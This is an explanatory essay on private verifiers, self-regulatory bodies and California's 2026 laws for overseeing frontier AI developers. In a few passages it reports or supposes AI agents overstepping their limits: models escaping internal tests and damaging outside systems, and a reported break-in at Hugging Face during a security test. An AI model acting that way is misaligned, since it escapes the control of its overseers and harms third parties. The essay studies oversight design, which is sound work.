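# Private intermediary institutions in government oversight of powerful technologies

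## What private oversight bodies do and how governments use them

A private intermediary is a non-government body that stands between a regulator and the firms it regulates and does some of the oversight. Examples include laboratories that test kettles before they go on sale and accounting firms that audit listed companies. Governments use these bodies because they have specialists, equipment or access that the state lacks, and sometimes because legislators want the state to do less.

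Lawmakers are now extending this old practice to artificial intelligence. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An IVO is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check whether AI systems or their developers meet set criteria. The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

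### Six jobs under one word

"Oversight" covers at least six jobs. For an electric kettle, a committee sets a limit on how hot the handle may get. A laboratory boils the kettle and measures the handle. Someone certifies the kettle, or formally states that it meets the requirement. Another body accredits the laboratory, or finds it competent to do this work. Inspectors later return to the factory to audit whether the kettles still match the one tested. If they don't, somebody withdraws the certification mark, orders a recall or imposes a fine.

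What a standard requires determines what a certificate can show. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic describe two very different AI standards in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires a business to adopt a responsible-AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records. The business chooses the technical details, so a certificate is evidence that it has a process but poor evidence of how its models behave. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. A tester can fail a model for missing these thresholds, though Hadfield and Clark say the effect on quality and cost is unknown.

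Some standards also involve political choices. An ISO report on bias in AI, for example, offers statistical measures for a harm that courts otherwise judge under discrimination law. That makes it harder to treat as engineering than the steam boiler safety standards that the private Franklin Institute wrote in 1836, whose goal of preventing explosions was uncontroversial. Hadfield and Clark call this a "democratic deficit", because the experts making these choices mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standard and don't answer to voters.

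A test produces a measurement, and certification compares it with a threshold, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The two are easy to confuse because the same laboratory often does both. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, bases his argument on this difference in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. Under his proposal, private testers would measure what AI systems can do against thresholds that Congress or an agency sets, and government would keep the coercive decisions.

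The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, seems to give private bodies a role well beyond measurement. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, independent auditors would check each year whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework, and for the very largest developers a licensed IVO would judge whether the framework is adequate to hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If this account is right, a private body would decide how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, at least for the developer under review.

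Accreditation applies the same scrutiny to the organizations that do the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight institution for AI auditors, modeled on financial auditing. The institution would set baseline standards for auditors, evaluate their compliance, grant and revoke credentials, and fine serious violators or refer them for enforcement. It would therefore do four of the six jobs, but would oversee auditors rather than developers.

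Private oversight bodies, like government ones, can lack the power to punish the companies they check. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to a White House plan for pre-release review, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Hadfield and Clark would let government authorise private regulators to collect fines. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl points out that Fathom's version drops this idea, so the only serious penalty an IVO could impose would cut off its own income.

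Established industries divide the jobs in quite different ways. The table describes American practice, except for medical devices.

| Job | Securities brokers | Aircraft | Medical devices (EU) | Nuclear power | Electrical goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); FINRA, an industry body | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); private bodies add detail | EU legislators; private standards organisations add detail | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC); engineering societies; the operators' own institute | Private standards organisations |
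| Test | FINRA and SEC examiners | Manufacturers, with FAA oversight | Manufacturers and laboratories | Operators; NRC inspectors | Private laboratories, such as Underwriters Laboratories |
| Certify | SEC registers firms; FINRA admits them | FAA, relying partly on manufacturers' staff | Notified bodies (mostly private certifiers), except for most low-risk devices | NRC licenses plants | The same laboratories |
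| Accredit the certifier | SEC registers FINRA | FAA authorises the staff it relies on | National authorities | No separate certifier of plants | Federal workplace-safety agency, for equipment used at work |
| Audit over time | FINRA; SEC | FAA | Notified bodies; national authorities | NRC; the operators' institute | The laboratories, by factory visits |
| Punish | FINRA; SEC | FAA | National authorities; notified bodies withdraw certificates | NRC | Laboratories withdraw the mark; public agencies seek recalls |

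A public agency can punish companies in every column of the table, but a private body's decision often takes effect first. For example, a device maker that loses its certificate can lose its market before any official fines it.

### Regulator, intermediary, target

The usual picture of regulation has two parties, a regulator (R) that makes rules and a target (T) that obeys them. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, put a third party between them:

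R → I → T

The intermediary (I) is any actor that works, directly or indirectly, "in conjunction with a regulator to affect the behavior of a target". The definition is deliberately broad. An earlier conference abstract, *Intermediaries in Regulatory Governance*, counts accounting firms, campaign groups, government agencies and even states as intermediaries. An intermediary does not have to specialise in oversight. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that airlines already verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and that banks keep records and block illicit money. It proposes a similar role for companies that rent out computing power. They would secure their infrastructure, record who uses large amounts of computing, verify what those customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off.

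In the regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model, rules pass from regulators through intermediaries to the companies being regulated, but intermediaries can also influence the rules. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) cites the auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council, a private programme for sustainable fishing. These auditors became experts in the council's rules by applying them, and their expertise gave them influence over the next version. Intermediaries may also take money from the companies they check. California's new registry scheme is for AI evaluators, who, Jefferson Public Radio reports, sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. The choice of intermediary therefore matters a good deal, because intermediaries have goals of their own, as *Enriching the RIT framework*,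 the closing article of the 2017 volume on the model, points out.

### How law gives a private act public effect

A private laboratory's opinion binds nobody by itself. Governments give such acts force in at least seven ways:

- Copying a standard into regulation: the NRC incorporates codes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers into its own rules, so a plant that breaches those provisions breaches the law.
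- Accepting a certificate as proof of compliance: the federal workplace-safety agency accepts the mark of a recognised private laboratory on electrical equipment.
- Licensing: the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the IVOs that assess the largest AI developers.
- Delegation of rule-making: FINRA writes rules for American brokers, subject to the SEC's review.
- Conditions on procurement: the US Defense Department is phasing in a rule under which some contractors need a cybersecurity certificate from a private assessor.
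- A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a firm that meets a stated standard or holds a certificate: under the Fathom proposal, a developer that opts in to an IVO's checks gains partial protection from liability.
- Contract: the NRC pays outside specialists for technical analysis and makes the licensing decision itself.

A 1995 US statute directs federal agencies to use standards from private voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency can use a standard without making it compulsory. The FAA calls DO-178C, a private standard for aircraft software, "an acceptable means of compliance", which leaves a manufacturer free to propose another. Private standards may be behind a paywall. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice held that the public must have free access to standards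 that EU law references as a way to show compliance.

Copied standards and delegated rules bind every firm in their scope, while procurement conditions and safe harbours encourage voluntary compliance. A developer facing enormous lawsuits may not feel free to decline a safe harbour, however. In the United States, the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation bars private bodies from exercising government power unless a public agency controls them. Freedman answers that IVOs would only measure and assess, as financial auditors do. That answer fits his own proposal better than a scheme in which the verifier decides what risk is acceptable.

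Governments can also find it hard to take back the authority they give private bodies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tied requirements for financial firms to the grades that private credit rating agencies gave to borrowers and loans. After the crisis, they tried to stop relying on those grades. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, finds that this was difficult and did little to reduce the agencies' actual power, because regulators had few substitutes and investors still followed the grades. He expects similar difficulty wherever the intermediary was already powerful, received a lot of authority, or has held it for a long time.

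### Industry capture and political capture

Industry capture occurs when oversight is bent to serve the firms being overseen. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. In the version familiar from AI debates, established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more widely, as any policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying that leads to good policy is therefore not capture. The 17 experts interviewed for the paper worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation. Too little regulation is thus now feared at least as much as the excessive regulation Stigler described. The paper also lists "private regulator capture", in which companies influence the auditors or standards bodies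 that do regulatory work.

Political capture means using oversight to serve the officials or party in power. An agency might go easy on a company because its chief executive supports the president, or investigate one because its chief executive doesn't. Freedman's case for IVOs starts with this risk. In 2026 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, that the president can remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will. Freedman concludes that no legal design will keep such an agency out of politics, so bodies outside government should do the measuring.

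Protecting oversight from capture by industry can make it more vulnerable to capture by the president, and vice versa. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on the record of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil for the idea of separating public from private interests, with binding rules for contacts between government and industry. This separation leaves more of the work with officials, whom a president can now dismiss. Moving the work to private bodies reduces the president's control, but those bodies need income, and the developers have the money to provide it.

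Analysts disagree about whether competition among private oversight bodies helps. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that it lowers the risk of capture because a provider that loses credibility loses business, and cites rating agencies as an example. Scholl cites the same agencies as a warning. Before 2008, the banks that packaged loans also paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl's argument is stronger, because competition rewards accuracy when the paying customer is harmed by errors, and the banks paying for these ratings were selling the packaged loans.

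Both kinds of capture can occur together. Under the White House plan that Hatheway criticises, industry executives and government officials would have designed the review together, and intelligence officials might have overseen it.

### Mediating institutions

Another argument for private bodies rests on their place between the individual and the state rather than on their expertise. *To Empower People*, a 1977 pamphlet on American welfare policy by Peter Berger and Richard John Neuhaus, urged government to work through mediating institutions, which stand "between the individual in his private life and the large institutions of public life". The chief ones were neighbourhood, family, church and voluntary association. As Wilfred McClay recounts in First Things' *Mediating Institutions*, Berger and Neuhaus accepted that the welfare state was there to stay, but they feared a society with nothing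 between the individual and the state.

In regulation, an intermediary institution is a body between the state and private parties that has some authority of its own and so limits what either can do to the other. This stretches the term considerably, because Berger and Neuhaus wrote about institutions that stand between individuals and "megastructures". *Making Others Conditions Our Own* (Rasmussen) quotes a passage that counts big business and big labour as megastructures, along with government bureaucracies. An auditor between the Commerce Department and OpenAI therefore stands between two megastructures. In *Mediating Structures*, Kerrine and Neuhaus (1979) valued churches and families partly because people most often take part in public life through them, a role that auditing firms don't play.

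A church has its own members and its own reasons to exist, whereas an IVO would depend on the government for its licence and on the companies it oversees for its fees. It would therefore have little independent support if either pressured it. According to First Things' *to be citizens again* (1996), government funding and regulation had made even the original intermediary institutions resemble the programmes they were meant to replace.

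Dean Ball's *On Private Governance*, published in Hyperdimensional, argues for dispersing power through private bodies. Ball says people rightly hold governments to slow and predictable procedures because governments can imprison them, while private bodies without that power can experiment more freely with rules. He distinguishes this from letting the industry govern itself, wants government to oversee the private bodies, and admits that trusting them is a risk. His argument is about restraining the state, so separate evidence is needed on whether the same bodies could restrain a frontier developer.

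### Five designs and four questions

Proposals for frontier AI combine these jobs and legal routes in five main ways:

1. Government sets the required outcomes and licenses several IVOs, and each developer chooses one and pays it.
2. Frontier developers join a single self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency.
3. Developers carry liability insurance, and insurers set conditions and prices according to the risk each developer poses.
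4. Legislators write broad requirements, private standards organisations supply the detail, and certifiers check compliance.
5. A public regulator makes the rules and the decisions itself and hires private contractors for work that its own staff cannot do.

Supporters and critics of private oversight disagree on four questions. The first is whether private bodies resist political pressure better than agencies do. Freedman assumes they do, while Scholl denies it, citing vaccines, whose safety record has not kept them out of politics. The second is who should choose and pay the verifier, since a developer that can switch verifiers can put pressure on all of them. The third is whether private bodies have the skill to judge frontier models and can get enough access to them. The fourth is whether governments can supervise the bodies they rely on. An essay in The Dispatch warns that private governance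 would give officials ever less reason to understand the technology in detail. Without that understanding, a supervisor would have trouble telling a good verifier from a bad one.

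## Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes that government decide what the AI industry must achieve, while licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it. The argument for this division is that legislatures know roughly what the public wants from AI but lack the specialists to turn it into requirements for a particular model, and models change faster than statutes. Companies have the specialists, but they don't answer to the public when they regulate themselves.

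### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market

The scheme is easiest to follow with an ordinary product, such as driverless cars:

1. Government sets an outcome, for example a ceiling on serious accidents per million miles. It leaves the choice of sensors and software to others.
2. Government licenses several private regulators that it thinks can hold their clients to that ceiling.
3. Every carmaker must buy oversight from one of them. It can compare them on cost and efficiency, and it can switch.
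4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. Hadfield and Clark also expect it to invent new methods, some of which would use AI.
5. Government counts the accidents. A regulator whose clients exceed the ceiling loses its licence.

All the licensed regulators must keep their clients' accidents below the same ceiling, so they can compete on price and method. If one competes by being lenient, its clients' accidents should rise until it loses its licence. Hadfield and Clark's proposal therefore depends on the government's ability to judge results well, even in an industry whose engineering it doesn't understand. That seems a reasonable expectation for cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare two regulators within a year or two.

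Judging regulators by results is harder in frontier AI, because the outcomes that legislators most want to prevent are rare. Suppose one regulator is so lax that its clients have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a careful rival keeps the chance at 0.2 per cent. After five years, the careful regulator has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90 per cent chance, so a government that judged by results would probably renew both licences.

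Officials could measure something more frequent, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, as the Chinese standard for generative AI does. But they would then be choosing technical thresholds again, which the scheme was meant to spare them. Private regulators could also compete by coaching their clients to pass the test. Regulatory markets therefore look more convincing for common harms like fraud than for the catastrophes that dominate the debate about frontier developers.

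### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball took much of his inspiration from Hadfield and Clark, but he addressed a different problem. American law already governs frontier AI by default through tort, the body of law under which people sue over injuries and losses. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that lawsuits are a bad way to police what customers do with a model.

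Ball thinks AI models are becoming infrastructure, like the phone network, and a fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. Negligence cases often depend on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. People can misuse intelligence for almost anything, so it is hard to say what a developer could not have foreseen. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. The AI agent Manus, from a startup called Monica AI, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball expects that anyone it harmed would find Anthropic the easiest target, whatever Anthropic's share of the blame. Even successful claims are wasteful, because by the estimates he cites, victims receive about half the money courts award, compared with 85 per cent under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

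In an essay in Hyperdimensional, he also argues that a developer that discovers a remote but terrible danger has a reason to keep quiet about it, so that it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This is probably his best point, because outsiders can't prepare for dangers they don't know about. His scheme would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because a developer that knew of a danger and did nothing would look reckless, and reckless developers lose the scheme's protection.

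Under this scheme, a legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer may choose a body, meet its standards and submit to an annual audit. In return for accepting this higher standard of care, the developer gains immunity from tort claims over harm that others cause by misusing its model.

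Ball wrote several exceptions into the shield. It doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, such as when a system escapes from an internal test and defrauds strangers. Nor does it block claims under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. The Hyperdimensional essay proposes broader protection for developers than the paper does, with a safe harbour from all tort liability in the state. Ball would also accept a weaker shield. It could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage, or it could become a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the plaintiff proves otherwise.

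A victim of misuse can't recover anything from a certified developer that was merely negligent. Ball praises the vaccine programme for compensating injured people cheaply, but that programme has a fund to pay them, and his proposal doesn't include one.

### Several verifiers and one blunt penalty

Ball wants the commission to license several private bodies because he expects a single regulator to accumulate rules and costs. One body might specialise in startups and another in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A newcomer might use AI agents to monitor developers continuously, which no agency does now. A licensed body could also pass safety research between rival developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. It would oversee the whole company rather than certify each model, because developers now update their models almost weekly and a certificate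 for one version would soon be out of date.

The commission could approve verifiers, investigate them and their clients, and revoke licences, but it would have no broad power to write rules. Ball limits its powers to prevent political interference and mission creep. In the federal version, its members would include the heads of relevant science and standards offices, along with people appointed by Congress and the president, ideally from outside government.

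He also sees a danger that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. To deter this, he would let the commission revoke a verifier's licence if it finds that the verifier ignored its clients' violations. Every client would then lose its liability protection at once. A developer that picks a notoriously lenient verifier could therefore lose its protection because of violations by the verifier's other clients.

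The threat of revoking a verifier's licence might work if there were twenty verifiers of similar size, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Suppose one verifier certifies five of the six largest. Revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that did nothing wrong, so a commission might easily settle for a warning. The threat therefore becomes less credible as more developers choose the same lax verifier, which is the situation it is meant to prevent. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Graduated penalties, with fines or a ban on new clients before revocation, would be easier to use.

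Verifiers also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people own shares in the companies that build them. Ball suggests having them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, or setting a legal cap on the proportion of staff from industry. The developers would also be the verifiers' customers, which is another conflict of interest.

### Compulsion, liability and outcomes

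Hadfield and Clark would make every developer buy oversight, while Ball would let developers stay out, or leave at any time and return to ordinary tort law. He presents this as a market test of his system against the existing one. But the test only measures what developers prefer, because the people a model might harm don't get to choose between the two systems.

Because entry is voluntary, the scheme also depends on developers' fear of lawsuits. A liability shield is worth much more to a rich company with hundreds of millions of users than to a small lab that couldn't pay a large judgment anyway, yet the small lab may have weaker safeguards. If courts tend to side with developers, no developer has much reason to join.

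The most important difference is that in a regulatory market, government sets the acceptable level of harm before it licenses anybody. Ball has each private body write its own standards and lets lawmakers set targets later, when they have real data on incidents. That is a realistic response to the problem of rare catastrophes. But it gives up the shared limit on harm that was supposed to stop private regulators from competing on leniency, and relies instead on the threat of collective revocation.

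Fathom's model falls between the two. Entry is voluntary, as in Ball's, but Congress or an agency sets the thresholds. This seems the most coherent of the three on paper, because verifiers couldn't lower the thresholds to attract clients. The model still needs someone in government who knows where to set them.

### One developer's path through the scheme

A hypothetical developer, Tern, sells a chatbot and a coding agent in a state that has enacted Ball's proposal. The state has licensed three verifiers. Alder tests every major update and charges a lot. Cedar handles only open-weight models, which Tern doesn't make. Tern chooses the third, Birch, which audits once a year, the legal minimum.

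Birch's published standard requires Tern to monitor for illicit requests, resist attempts to get around its safeguards and check its training data for hidden vulnerabilities. Tern passes and receives its certificate.

In March a fraudster uses Tern's chatbot to talk a retired teacher out of her savings. She sues Tern. The court dismisses the case because a customer misused the product and the teacher can't show that Tern was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. She can still sue the fraudster if she can find him.

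In June a model that Tern is testing internally breaks out of its test environment and damages a hospital supplier's computers. The supplier sues too, and this time the certificate doesn't help Tern, because no customer was involved. Harm of this kind has already happened. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July.

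By autumn Tern is short of computing power and quietly switches off its misuse monitoring at night. Birch's auditor notices. If Birch does its job and revokes the certificate, Tern can go on selling, but it will have no legal protection when the next fraud victim sues. It can also apply to Alder, which will presumably ask why it left Birch. Tern would be in more trouble under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, because it would need a new regulator to stay in business.

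Birch might also put Tern's fees ahead of its own standards and say nothing. If thieves then used the unmonitored hours to steal a million people's data, the commission would investigate, Birch would lose its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. Ball tells a similar story in Hyperdimensional about two invented companies, Ganthropic and BlopenAI. He expects the innocent client to find another verifier easily and the guilty one to struggle because nobody wants the risk. He doesn't say whether the clients would lose protection for harm that had already happened or only for later harm, which could decide whether the million people in this example have a case.

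### What California did to the idea

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators then replaced its contents with a scheme much like Ball's, and removed most of that scheme over the next seventeen months.

In the first AI version, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify models and applications. Their plans would have had to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models that act on their own or escape. Certification would have given the developer an affirmative defence, so it could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model held a certificate. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable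 presumption of reasonable care.

A Senate committee held SB 813 on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Articles from the following months reasonably called the bill dead, and described a liability shield that isn't in the law. Senator Jerry McNerney, its author, revived it in January 2026 without the shield. The new version would have created a state commission on AI standards, and a later one would have had the state write minimum and advanced safety standards. Amendments of 24 August removed both provisions. The software trade group BSA welcomed the removals in a letter to legislators, but still thought a state framework premature. Six days later the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed without opposition. Newsom signed it on 9 September.

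The enacted text, as GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces it, doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one or ending its designation. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must consider each applicant's expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge market rates to the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

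The liability shield has been reduced to one sentence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law-firm summary on Mondaq acknowledges that the meaning is unclear and suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. But the provision covers any audit, including one that went badly, so a plaintiff could presumably use a damning audit report as evidence against the developer.

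Two late changes to California's law are important. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final law defines it as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. This moves California away from testing how models behave and towards checking how companies manage them, and that focus on management is the weakness of the ISO management standard for AI. The earlier draft also defined an IVO as a body with no financial dependence on the company it assesses. The final text rules out operational and management dependence, and addresses financial dependence through its rules on payment.

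California has created a state-approved credential, but the government sets no outcomes, developers have no duty to buy oversight, and those that do get no real legal protection. The credential could still be worth having, since customers, investors and insurers may ask for an IVO's opinion even if no law requires it. But an IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, funding and governance, and needn't include its findings about any developer, so outsiders may learn little about the models themselves.

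### Compulsory registration for auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter, but only with auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the same agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

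Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably seem to impair their objectivity. Mondaq's summary adds that they can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit within the past twelve months. Their reports, which go to the client, must describe the client's deficiencies and how to fix them, whether it followed its own safety standards, and the limits of the audit. Accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board get partial exemptions, and the board investigates complaints about them.

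California lets companies build frontier models without an audit, but it requires auditors to register before performing a covered audit of one. This is a little odd, though the order makes some sense, because a legislature that plans to require audits later will want competent auditors first.

Newsom seems to be heading that way. On 18 September he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brings the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and the registry to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. State officials must also recommend changes to the law by 16 November 2026. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the ideas under study:

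- Frontier developers would have to host an IVO inside their labs for regular audits.
- The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that they already file with the state would need verification, under standards that an IVO considers adequate.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would keep checking that it works.
- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

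None of this is binding yet. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. If legislators adopted the proposal on verification, participation would be compulsory, as in a regulatory market, but an IVO would decide which standards are good enough, whereas Hadfield and Clark had government choose the outcomes.

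The table compares the two academic schemes with the Californian measures.

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who approves verifiers? | What do they check? | What does a developer gain in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Government | Whatever achieves the government's outcomes | Permission to operate |
| Ball | No | A government commission | Standards that each private body writes | Shield from tort claims over customer misuse |
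| SB 813, drafts of spring 2025 | No | Attorney general | Models and applications, under the certifier's own risk plan | A defence, later a presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813, as enacted | No | Government Operations Agency | AI risks, by methods that the IVO proposes | A court can take the audit into account |
| AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Government Operations Agency | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing of its own |
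| Proposals under the executive order | Yes, if they run frontier labs | Government Operations Agency | Safety filings, the kill switch and practices inside the lab | Nothing proposed so far |

### Who is asking for verifiers

Most of the people who developed this model have some stake in it. The Senate floor analysis, *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), names Fathom as the source of the bill. A law that creates IVOs is a success for Fathom whether or not the IVOs work well.

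Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote both of his pieces. He disclosed this and said he had played no part in drafting or reviewing legislation. In 2026 he joined OpenAI, which faces the kind of lawsuit his proposal would block. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy oversight under the scheme he and Hadfield designed. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names Hadfield as one of four expert advisers on the new order, so she is now helping the state decide whether to make verification compulsory.

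None of this makes their arguments wrong, and Clark's interest, if anything, runs against his proposal, unless one suspects that large developers like rules that small ones can't afford to follow. The liability shield deserves more suspicion, since it was the part of the model that developers had most reason to want. California's legislators passed the rest without it, and the state will soon find out whether anyone volunteers for verification without that reward.

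### Other states and Congress

Other states also took up verification or auditing in 2026, through a pilot in Connecticut, a study in Virginia, and bills in Illinois and Ohio. Ball designed his scheme with adoption by multiple states in mind. A private verifier can work in many states at once, so a developer could satisfy several legislatures with one audit, provided that they accept the same verifiers. California's law goes some way toward this by requiring the agency to try to accept audits that a company has already commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere. But if each state writes its own criteria for verifiers, the verifiers will face the kind of patchwork that Ball wanted to avoid.

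A federal law could prevent that, and Ball would prefer one because he doubts that state governments can judge verifiers as well as a federal agency could. In Congress, the idea appears in a draft called the Great American AI Act and in the House's FRONTIER Act. As amuse on X describes it, the FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than to Ball's because its audits would be compulsory, but it lets the IVO judge what counts as an adequate safety framework. If government doesn't define "adequate" first, IVOs could compete for clients by defining it leniently. There are so few of the largest developers that losing one as a client could put a verifier out of business.

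The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early October 2026. The congressional elections on 3 November may change its chances of passing. Whatever the result, the bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of the current term in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

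## One industry body supervised by a government agency

A developer that can choose among competing verifiers can leave a strict one. A single self-regulatory organisation (SRO) removes that choice, because every company above some threshold must join it and only a government agency can overrule it.

Compulsory membership has other advantages. A body with access to every frontier developer could notice that two rivals had suffered the same near miss and hadn't told each other. It could also impose an expensive safeguard on all of them at once, so that none lost customers by adopting it first. The drawbacks are that if the industry captures the SRO, there is no stricter competitor to show how lax it has become, and that a mistake in its rules affects every developer.

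Most of the American proposals of 2026 are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

### Mark Thomas's blueprint

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a body might work. Thomas would start by covering any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. This is a crude proxy for danger because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, so Thomas expects a test of capabilities to replace it. He would have the supervising agency set that test, since the SRO's members might otherwise draw the boundary to suit themselves. Foreign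 developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, so that no company owned a seat. Only the board could remove a governor, so the president could not. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

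This double approval is the weakest part of the plan. On a board with seven independents and five industry governors, three industry votes could block any independent candidate. Thomas wants governors with the temperament of an activist investor, but industry governors have strong reasons to vote against such people. Electing the industry seats also makes more sense for 3,000 brokers than for six developers. Thomas accepts that each founding company may need its own seat during a transitional period, which could last a long time in an industry this small.

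The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, which would take effect only after the supervisor approved them. Thomas worries that an SRO would write one adequate set of rules and then stop, so he would give the supervisor a combination of two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard on a given subject, but can't impose consequences if the proposal is poor. The SEC can add to or delete from an SRO's rules itself. The AI supervisor could ask for a rule by a legal deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. To stop a politicised supervisor from taking over the drafting, the statute would limit the subjects it could address and let courts review disputes.

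Suppose examiners find that a developer skipped a biological-weapons test on a model that only its own staff use. Thomas's rules cover internal models, so this is a violation. The examiners, who work separately from the people who design the tests, would first try to resolve this by getting the test done. If the developer disputed the finding, the case would go to a formal hearing, and the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. The SRO would handle lighter penalties such as extra testing. The supervisor could also act directly against a developer, but would probably reserve this for large fines and for suspending models already on sale.

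Thomas expects members to want strict enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinised. That is true of rules that burden one company more than another, but when a safeguard costs all of them money, they share an interest in lax enforcement.

Good examiners are expensive. Thomas takes $1 million a year as a benchmark for an AI engineer, so a staff of 300 would cost about $300 million a year before computing costs. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $300 billion of computing would cover the salaries. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the rate, so that neither the SRO nor its opponents could change its budget at will. Spreading the cost this way would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer, though Google both sells computing power and builds frontier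 models, and would pay a good part of the levy.

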